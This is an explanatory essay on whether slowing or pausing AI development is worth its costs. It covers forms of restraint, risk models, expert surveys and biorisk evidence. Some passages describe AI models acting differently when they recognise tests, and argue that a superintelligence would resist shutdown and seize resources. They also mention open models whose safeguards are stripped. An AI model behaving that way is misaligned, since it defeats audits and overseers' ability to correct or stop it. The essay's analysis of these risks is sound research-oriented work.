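# Does restraining AI development save more than it costs?

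## What restraint means and what is being compared

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking. Some researchers fear that a company will succeed before anyone knows how to control such a system, and that humanity will not survive. They propose slowing or pausing the work. But a slowdown can also do harm by prolonging other dangers, delaying cures, leaving the technology to less careful people, or requiring an enforcement system that is itself dangerous.

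In a footnote to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) describes a tradeoff between scenarios in which people die because nobody restrained AI and scenarios in which the restraint itself makes things worse. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and would be bound by any serious restraint. He wrote the essay on his own behalf, not his employer's.

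Capability restraint here means deliberately slowing, steering or stopping the development of more capable AI for the sake of safety. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) includes slower progress across the whole field, for example because funding falls, and a shift of people and money from riskier work to other projects. She also includes halting particular categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety, which could allow most AI research to continue.

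### The outcomes people fear

Superintelligence, which nobody has built, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems pursue aims that humans did not intend and humans cannot stop them. A system without malice would be enough to cause this if it had learned to pursue a measurable stand-in for what its makers wanted and could outplan anyone trying to switch it off. Alignment research is the attempt to prevent this by making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their makers intend.

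Existential catastrophe is a wider term, covering human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, follows a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom under which the loss must be permanent. A totalitarian regime that lasted forever would qualify, but a disaster that killed most people alive would not if the survivors eventually recovered. This matters here because a badly designed restraint regime might produce an irreversible tyranny, which the definition puts in the same category as a takeover by machines.

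### Restraint, safety progress and risk evaluation

Restraint by itself does not make any AI system safer. In an earlier essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith described restraint as one of three "security factors", along with safety progress and risk evaluation, and used a simple model to show how they fit together.

Each developer in the model has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built or released, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build and release safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range through better ways of shaping what an AI system tries to do, tighter limits on what it could do if it went wrong, and stronger defences in the wider world. Risk evaluation locates the frontier and the range, and forecasts where the next step would put them. Its tools include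 safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to build or use, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Capability restraint holds the frontier back until the range catches up.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation). Restraint is their ability to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime. Standing still gains them nothing if they have no lamp, and they need the flashlight to tell when to stop and when to move again.

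The model is heavily simplified, as its author admits. AI capability has many dimensions, and safety is a matter of degree, so the edge of the safe range depends on what probability of failure people will tolerate. A harder complication is that many developers are involved, each with its own frontier, safe range and tolerance for risk, and a careful developer can still be harmed by what another releases.

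### Who does the restraining

Some forms of restraint need only one willing developer. The mildest is burning a lead, which means the front-runner slows down for safety while staying ahead. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability. A company with a nine-month lead could spend six months on testing and alignment research and still be ahead. The time available can never exceed the lead, though, and leads tend to be short when everyone is racing.

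A developer can also drop out of the race, which means slowing or stopping even if it falls behind. A laboratory might stop training larger models and move its staff to safety research that it shares freely. Carlsmith lists several possible motives. The developer may judge the risk too high, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will. It may hope to slightly ease the pressure on other developers, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. The companies that stay in the race remain as dangerous as they were.

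Domestic regulation binds every company in a country. In the version Carlsmith favours, a company could not legally take any potentially dangerous step until a neutral third party had certified its safety case for that step. Current practice is far less strict. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the severe risks of their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which also covers guidance from California's Senate Bill 53 and from a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Many such policies are based on the kind of conditional promise described in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model reaches a given dangerous capability, development must wait until certain safeguards are in place. China requires a filing for generative models, and more than 700 had completed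 it by the end of 2025, Lawfare reports, although controls on content are a large part of that system.

No international regulator exists for AI, so governments would have to agree on limits and check one another's compliance. They have done this for chemical weapons through a treaty, and for nuclear material through inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, which it believes would almost certainly be fatal if built with present methods.

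Finally, one power or a coalition might impose restraint on others by withholding essential inputs, threatening penalties, or sabotaging a project it considers too dangerous. American controls on the export of advanced AI chips to China are an imperfect example of withholding, because a country that slows its rival while racing ahead itself is mostly seeking advantage. Carlsmith is interested in cases where the fear of catastrophe that leads a country to restrain others would also lead it to hold itself back.

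Real arrangements would mix these forms. A treaty may depend on the threat of force against any country that leaves it. Countries could even agree to build their data centres where the other side can easily strike them, so that each can still stop the other if the agreement collapses.

### Stopping, approving and leaving alone

Any policy of restraint also has to specify what it forbids, what it allows in the meantime and how the forbidden work can resume. The simplest design forbids nearly everything and leaves the terms of resumption for later. But alignment research often needs advanced AI systems to study and work with, so such a broad ban may also stop the research that the pause was supposed to make time for. Supporters can reply that the danger is too pressing to wait for a better plan.

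Green-lighting is the process by which a restraint regime approves the next step of development. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers still compete. A domestic AI regulator could work in much the same way, reading a company's confidential safety case without sharing its contents with competitors. This is much harder between hostile states, since an American company would expect an international panel with Chinese members to pass its methods to Beijing.

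How long the restraint lasts depends largely on how strict the approval standard is. A regulator that demanded mathematical proof of safety might never approve anything, while one that accepted a modest remaining risk could approve a step within months. Carlsmith therefore thinks of restraint more as a series of approval decisions, one at each new level of capability, than as a single long pause. The standards can change if unapproved projects start to catch up.

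A program that reads medical scans poses no threat of taking over the world, so banning it would give up its benefits for nothing. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends limiting the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research itself, and actively encouraging the most helpful ones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability and build "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith takes the idea seriously but expects that relying on tool AI would lose more of the benefits than Aguirre hopes. The disagreement matters because the more good the permitted systems can do, the less people lose by waiting for the rest.

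### Harms that depend on the form

A company that drops out of the AI race creates no inspectorate and gives no government new powers, so the main risk is that it leaves the field to less scrupulous developers. Domestic rules carry a similar risk if a democracy slows down and an authoritarian rival does not. Carlsmith worries much less about domestic regulators gaining too much power, because an agency can approve AI systems without controlling any. He worries more about plans that would merge all advanced development into one project or rely on one country's military supremacy to hold everyone else back.

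The effects of a pause also depend on its design. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways a pause could do harm, and many of them apply only to certain kinds of pause. An exemption for national security would push the work out of civilian laboratories and into military ones. A ban on new AI systems that let progress in chips and algorithms continue would create an overhang, a build-up of computing power or methods that allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. A treaty might drive some members into secret programmes or set off a conflict over accusations of cheating. A pause that came too early might look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it was needed.

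The balance of benefits and drawbacks depends on the kind of restraint. A six-month delay at one company and a worldwide ban with inspectors share little beyond their purpose, so a successful argument against the ban may not work against the delay.

### Risks that build up and risks taken once

The comparison also involves two risks that behave differently over time. State risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe from remaining in the present condition. It includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misuse of existing AI, and it accumulates for as long as that condition lasts. Transition risk is the one-off chance that creating superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Waiting does not add to it, and may reduce it if people use the time well. The reference entry *State vs step risk*, which also calls transition risk "step risk", gives AI as perhaps the clearest example and notes that such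 risks carry no general presumption for or against delay.

To take some invented figures, suppose that creating superintelligence today would carry a transition risk of 20 percent, and that the state risk is half a percent a year until a successful transition removes it. Going ahead now gives humanity an 80 percent chance of surviving both risks. If five years of safety research would cut the transition risk to 15 percent, waiting raises that chance to about 83 percent (0.995⁵ × 0.85). If the research would cut it only to 18 percent, the gain and the loss nearly cancel. The result depends on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the transition risk. It also assumes, generously, that a successful transition would end the state risk, though the years afterward could have serious dangers of their own.

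People care about more than survival, and they disagree about whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Deaths from disease and old age during a delay then matter a great deal, and Bostrom used this view in his model of when to launch superintelligence. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count, so extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of those now alive.

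### The scenarios that decide the matter

Whether restraint is worthwhile depends on more than how likely AI is to kill everyone. Carlsmith separates how hard the alignment problem is, which is fixed by nature, from how well civilisation copes with it, which people can change. Restraint affects only how well civilisation copes. The overall chance of avoiding failure is the sum, over all versions of the problem, of the probability of each version multiplied by the chance of coping with it.

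The decisive scenarios are the possible futures in which restraining AI changes the outcome. If alignment is easy, restraint isn't needed, because even developers in a hurry will manage it. If alignment is so hard that ten more years of research would make no difference, a ten-year pause only delays the disaster. The decisive scenarios include futures that extra time would save, but also futures that would go well without restraint and badly with it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent should still oppose a particular treaty if they believe it would save three futures in a hundred and ruin five.

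These questions have become practical. In late 2026, AI systems often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation to pace the most advanced development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all, and that they may have no way of knowing when they are about to lose it. He recommends measures that would preserve this ability and that he thinks would sacrifice relatively little today. A government could adopt them without having decided whether it will ever want to restrain AI.

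## The argument that some futures are fatal without restraint

The argument for restraint rests on four claims: making advanced AI safe takes time, developers moving at full speed may not have enough time, restraint can give them more, and they will use the extra time well enough to change the outcome. Carlsmith calls the basic case obvious, and it is for anyone who accepts all four claims. But people have serious reasons to doubt each of them.

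### Making AI safe takes time

No developer knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company had found no solution and showed no clear sign of approaching one, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* from TMTPost. Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that developers barely understand how their systems work, have no robust way to steer them, and could need decades of research to gain the missing knowledge.

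The best objection is that today's models mostly behave well, and companies achieved this without a pause. If each new generation of models continues to be made safe as it is developed, no pause is needed. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes this case in detail for its own models. It argues that they probably lack strong hidden abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe fault affecting everything a model does, and that its safeguards would probably stop lesser faults from causing a catastrophe. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

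Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests left it less certain, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The outside check on the assessment was also limited. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's written report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

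Good behaviour in tests has become harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity went through each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts scored that high, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing on how this awareness changes what the model does. The model may act better when it suspects a test, or much the same. Until somebody measures the difference, a clean audit is weaker evidence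 that the model will behave well outside tests.

Present models also differ from the ones people fear. Hubinger considers today's models low-risk and worries about a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. Anthropic says one limit of its own assessment is that a model's abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. The record so far suggests that companies can keep up with systems they are still able to correct. It gives much less reason for confidence about a system that can outplan its testers, where one bad mistake might leave nobody to fix it.

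### Racing may leave too little time

Forecasters have struggled to keep up with AI. In late 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, as the mathematician Klainerman recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) described a model that had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

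Some survey evidence suggests that speed itself is dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed the same panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI directly kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and at 2 percent if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But rapid progress would also mean far more powerful AI in 2030, so some of the extra risk may come from the AI's power rather than the speed of its development.

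Klainerman doubts that there will be runaway AI progress. Some AI systems already improve parts of themselves, but only within goals and tests that people have set. He compares this to the attempt to make life from ordinary chemicals, where chemists can produce many of a cell's components but nobody has got them to sustain one another. He also argues that the great advances in science came from new concepts, and that those predicting an intelligence explosion have not explained how a machine optimising for a fixed target would invent them. If people still have to supply the main ideas, AI will improve at closer to a human pace, and safety researchers may have the time they need.

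Some recent measurements fit this picture. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, found that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI.

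The argument for restraint holds even without a runaway process, as long as dangerous systems arrive before anyone can make them safe. Ordinary competition could cause this, because a company that spends an extra year on safety falls a year behind its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit. AI may speed up safety research too, and Carlsmith places much of his hope in this, but he points out that the time the AI researchers have still matters.

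### Getting more time and using it

Restraint gains time only if someone can enforce it. Carlsmith thinks the supply of computing power may offer a way to do this, because developing the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and very few companies can make them. He guesses that a large coalition of committed countries could hold back the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful that it could do so for decades.

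The extra time must then do some good, which depends on how productive safety research is during it. Grace has heard the objection that people do their best safety work just before they build the dangerous system, when they can study something close to it. If so, a pause years too early achieves little. Someone can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and that developers are rushing, and still think a particular pause useless.

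### What experts expect

Estimates of the danger vary widely, partly because surveys ask about different things. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that the median was 5 percent for most of the survey's wordings and 10 percent for one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that questions framed around extinction promote the fear they are supposed to measure.

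More recent surveys have asked about nearer dates and lesser disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the years to 2030. The experts gave about a 17 percent chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 9 percent if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These estimates are high for a five-year period, but the threshold was low, since either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses counted as a catastrophe. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave only a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if progress is rapid.

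People inside the companies often give higher figures. Klainerman collects several to criticise the alarm they have caused. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) records individual estimates ranging from effectively zero to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent.

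It is hard to know whose opinion to trust. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the surveyed experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be the ones who study it. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience, who had chosen to attend, gave a median estimate of around 50 percent.

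None of these figures can be used directly to decide whether to restrain AI development. A forecast of catastrophe includes both disasters that restraint could prevent and disasters it couldn't. It also depends on how much restraint the forecaster expects. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Forecasters may give a low probability because they expect governments to intervene, so a low probability is not by itself a reason against intervention.

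### "Our plan is to die"

Carlsmith challenges opponents of restraint to deny that there is any realistic future in which unrestrained AI kills or disempowers humanity. If they admit that there are some, he writes, their position on those futures amounts to "our plan is to die".

This criticism is fair to someone who admits the danger and then stops thinking about it. It is less fair to someone who believes the available restraint would fail in exactly those futures, because supporters of restraint would then die in them too. It also doesn't apply to someone who opposes slowing down today but wants governments to prepare to stop AI later if the evidence gets worse. Carlsmith himself thinks the case for "building the brakes" is especially strong.

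The same charge can be made against supporters of restraint. Suppose that in some futures AI would have turned out well, but enforcing a ban leads to a permanent tyranny. Supporters who admit this are also accepting a plan for those futures, which is to live under the tyranny. Bostrom turns the charge against supporters in a different way. He argues that people are already dying of disease and old age, and superintelligence might save them, so "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that this argument ignores future generations, and that Bostrom never asks whether the world's population would consent to the gamble.

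Any policy will look terrible in the cases where it fails. Very rarely, a seat belt traps a driver in a burning car, and a critic could object that people who wear one have no plan for surviving such a crash. People wear them anyway because belts save drivers far more often than they trap them. The charge makes each side admit in which futures its policy would fail, but to choose between the policies we need to know how common those futures are.

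### Sorting the futures

Every possible future falls into one of four classes, depending on how it goes with and without a given form of restraint. The shares in this table are invented for illustration.

| Class of future | Without restraint | With successful restraint | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost unless restrained | Catastrophe | Fine | 15% |
| Lost either way | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 10% |
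| Fine either way | Fine | Fine, but later | 70% |
| Fine unless restraint spoils it | Fine | Ruined or badly damaged | 5% |

Restraint decides the outcome in only two classes of futures, those that are lost without it and those that it spoils. If a future is lost either way, a pause gives people a few more years at best. A pause also delays the benefits in futures that are fine either way, and this loss could be large because the class is so big.

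The size of the "lost unless restrained" class depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose racing leaves three years for serious safety work before superintelligence arrives, and restraint would add four. Restraint then saves only the futures in which alignment takes between three and seven years, so it matters most when alignment is neither easy nor out of reach. The table describes only one policy, because a future lost under a four-year pause might survive under a twenty-year one, though the longer pause would have more chances to do harm.

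Without restraint, 75 percent of the futures in the example turn out fine. Restraint that always worked would rescue another 15 percent and spoil 5 percent, raising the total to 85 percent. But real attempts often fail, and a failed attempt can still do damage, for example by making a democracy lose its lead over an authoritarian rival.

Suppose the attempt does its harm whether or not it succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, it rescues 7.5 futures in 100 and spoils 5, so it is still worth making. If it succeeds a fifth of the time, it rescues only 3 and does more harm than good. It breaks even at a success rate of one third, where it rescues 5 and spoils 5.

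Doing harm every time is a pessimistic assumption, since a treaty that nobody signs can't turn into a tyranny. More generally, let *p* be the share of futures that are lost unless restrained and *q* the share that restraint would spoil. Let *s* be the chance that the attempt succeeds and *h* the chance that it does its harm. The attempt is worth making, if we ignore the cost of delay, when

*p* × *s* > *q* × *h*.

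With the shares in the table, restraint is worth trying only if success is more than a third as likely as harm. If only successful restraint does harm, *s* and *h* are equal, so even a small chance of success makes restraint worth trying.

The calculation so far counts all bad outcomes as equally bad, but many people would disagree. Restraint might leave the future poorer or less free without ending it. If that harm is half as bad as extinction, an attempt at restraint that always causes it needs to succeed only a sixth of the time to break even. But some people think a permanent tyranny full of suffering would be worse than extinction. If it were twice as bad, the attempt would have to succeed two thirds of the time to break even, and if it were three times as bad, it would have to succeed every time. An AI takeover that left people alive but powerless might also be less bad than extinction,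 so the harm that restraint is meant to prevent needs the same adjustment.

Delay also raises the required success rate. With equal weights, if every attempt brings a delay that reduces the value of each future that is fine either way by 1 percent, the total loss across 70 futures in 100 is 0.7 of a future, and the required success rate rises from 33 to 38 percent. If the delay reduces their value by 5 percent, the required rate is about 57 percent. Including the loss from delay in the rescued futures would raise these figures slightly. The loss could be far below 1 percent on an impersonal view, because a few years are a tiny part of a future that might last for millions, but it could be much higher on a person-affecting view.

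### If doom is nearly certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would fill in the table very differently. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

Their case starts with how companies make AI. Developers don't write a model's aims into it directly but adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and the resulting aims may match the intended ones only in situations like those in training. Almost any aim would give a superintelligence reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. It could destroy humanity just by taking the resources we need to survive and using them for something else. We couldn't outwit it, and we couldn't learn from the mistake because we wouldn't survive the first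 real failure.

Dario Amodei distrusts this kind of reasoning and says, in a passage Haggstrom quotes, that people who don't build AI systems misjudge "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". Haggstrom answers that Amodei owes everyone an explanation if his experience shows why this particular story is wrong. The lack of a second try is the hardest part of the case to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on how present models behave. But near-certainty of disaster requires every step to hold almost every time. The step from slightly wrong aims to lethal ones is the shakiest, and nobody can test it on a system like the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

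If almost all futures are lost without restraint, restraint can do little harm. For example, if 98 out of 100 futures would be lost without it, it can ruin at most the other 2, and a policy that saved 3 of the 98 would be worth having even if it ruined both.

But a short pause might not rescue even 3. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that present-day humans are not clever enough to solve alignment, so they would use a pause to create people who are. Carlsmith expects that enhancing biological brains and then waiting for the enhanced people to do the research would take more than a decade. On this view, a three-year pause would rescue almost none of the doomed futures unless it led to a much longer one.

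Even someone who gives Yudkowsky and Soares only a one-in-ten chance of being right should add nearly ten percentage points to the share of lost futures. But if the proposal is a three-year pause, almost all of those points belong under "lost either way", where they don't affect the sum. They count in favour of restraint only if the restraint could last long enough to help.

### If the danger is small

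The argument is weaker for people who think extinction is unlikely, because restraint could save fewer futures. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. Suppose that restraint could in principle save all of those futures and that it works half the time. It would then save 1.5 futures in 100. If the delay reduced the value of the other 97 by 1 percent, that loss would be equivalent to losing almost one future, leaving a net gain of about half a future to offset every other harm that restraint might do.

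With a 1 percent risk, the same delay would lose about twice as much as it saved. Carlsmith criticises supporters of restraint who talk as though it would be worthwhile even at that level of risk, without asking how quickly safety research is reducing the risk.

A low estimate of the risk of extinction is a good reason to oppose a long worldwide ban, but it leaves room for less drastic measures. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 over the danger of extinction, Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reported that security experts wanted to respond to known incidents with tighter oversight, not panic. Klainerman asks for more. He thinks the fear of extinction is widely exaggerated, yet he wants companies to stop trying to surpass humans at everything and instead build tools for science, medicine and industry. His proposal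 is close to Aguirre's "tool AI", and the leading companies would have to change course to follow it.

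## Other dangers that continue during a pause

Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the other sources of state risk would still threaten humanity during a pause. If safe superintelligence would reduce these dangers, each year of delay would add a year of avoidable exposure to them, even if the pause were perfectly run and everyone obeyed it.

### How long humanity should wait

Damon Binder worked out the trade-off in a short model in 2021. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a study of how regulators could pace AI companies, uses a version of the model's central condition. Binder supposes that humanity can build superintelligence whenever it chooses. If the system is aligned, humanity reaches a good future and stays safe; otherwise, humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to make the good future as likely as possible.

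If the state risk is λ a year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−λt). If the transition risk is then r(t), the launch has a chance of 1 − r(t) of succeeding. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a good future:

P(t) = e^(−λt) × (1 − r(t)).

Waiting lowers the first factor and, if safety research is working, raises the second. Taking the derivative shows that P is still rising as long as

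yearly fall in r > λ × (1 − r).

The right-hand side is the state risk multiplied by the chance that a launch today would succeed, because a nuclear war next year destroys a good future only if the launch would have led to one.

To get a date, Binder assumes that transition risk falls by a constant proportion δ each year. The yearly fall is then δ × r, so waiting helps while δr is greater than λ(1 − r). Rearranging this gives the level of transition risk at which humanity should stop waiting:

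r = λ / (λ + δ).

If state risk is 0.1 percent and safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining transition risk each year, the threshold is about 1 percent. A transition risk of 20 percent would fall to that level after about 30 years. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of state risk. Launching immediately would give an 80 percent chance of a good future in every row.

| State risk per year | Launch when transition risk falls to | Wait, starting from 20% | Chance of a good future |
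|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 0.6% | 35 years | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.3% | 2.9% | 19 years | 92% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |

Underestimating the state risk can lead to a pause that is too long. If the risk is really 1 percent a year and humanity waits 30 years, the chance of a good future drops to 73 percent, compared with 80 percent for launching at once. At that level, a pause of more than 22 years would do more harm than good even if it made AI perfectly safe, because the state risk alone would add up to more than the 20 percent risk of launching at once. At 0.1 percent a year, the limit is 223 years.

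A shorter pause is much less sensitive to the error. A ten-year pause gives a 92 percent chance of a good future if the state risk is 0.1 percent, and 84 percent if it is 1 percent. The first figure is most of the way to the best possible result at that level of risk, and the second is almost equal to the best possible result at the higher level. Most of the benefit comes in the early years because transition risk is falling fastest then.

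The model also implies that if state risk never falls towards zero, humanity should eventually launch, however dangerous the technology remains. A catastrophe would otherwise be certain in the end, so even a small chance of a safe launch is better than waiting forever. But at a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is a thousand years, so this is a weak reason to hurry.

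### How large the other dangers are

Almost all of the state risk comes from human activity rather than natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural existential risk is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of natural disasters and the survival of other mammals.

People usually start from Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* for human-made risks. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Carlsmith reads Ord's total for everything except AI as roughly 6 percent and rounds it up to 10 percent, or 0.1 percent a year.

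These are educated guesses, and forecasters disagree about how to rank the dangers. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the 169 participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament thought biological threats less likely than either nuclear war or AI to cause human extinction, but Ord thought engineered pandemics more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. An estimate for a whole century is also a poor guide to the next decade. If much of the danger comes from biotechnology that nobody has invented yet, the risk in the next few years is lower than the century's average.

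Using his rounded figure, Carlsmith estimates that a delay is worthwhile only if safety research lowers transition risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. The lower figure counts only existential risk and is close to the 0.08 points that Binder's condition gives when transition risk is 20 percent. The upper figure reflects the deaths of individuals during the delay. He thinks research could easily reduce risk this fast for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

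His biggest doubt is whether state risk would stay so low. A world that had paused just short of superintelligence would already have very capable AI, and he finds it plausible that these systems would help people make biological weapons faster than defences could improve.

### Whether existing AI makes waiting more dangerous

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 percent if AI enabled many more science graduates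 to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack.

Both forecasts depend on how much AI helps people in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

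So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely. This is good evidence against a tenfold effect in 2025, but it doesn't show that there was no effect.

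The result still surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed. After learning the real figure, forecasters lowered their median estimate of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

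A later trial might well find a larger effect. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' clumsiness was only part of the problem. The models' advice had become more accurate by 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

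Trained scientists need less help than novices. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, CBS News reported. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily, since no law provided a safeguard.

A company can block users only if it controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that releasing dangerous models this way creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open model of mid-2026 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been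 six to ten months for most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI found that open models lag by an average of about four months across AI abilities in general.

Meanwhile, the closed models are improving fast. The Decoder reports a study that found the length of hacking tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If a pause stopped only the leading companies, open models could catch up with them within months, and the state risk would rise during the pause.

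This danger would probably rise without a pause too, because continued development produces stronger closed models, and open ones follow a few months behind. A pause that also covered open models would stop the rise, although the world would then live with the existing models for longer. Such a pause would also give defenders more time to repair software and prepare for an outbreak before the next big advance. Carlsmith concludes that the growing danger is partly an argument for pausing earlier, if anyone is going to pause at all.

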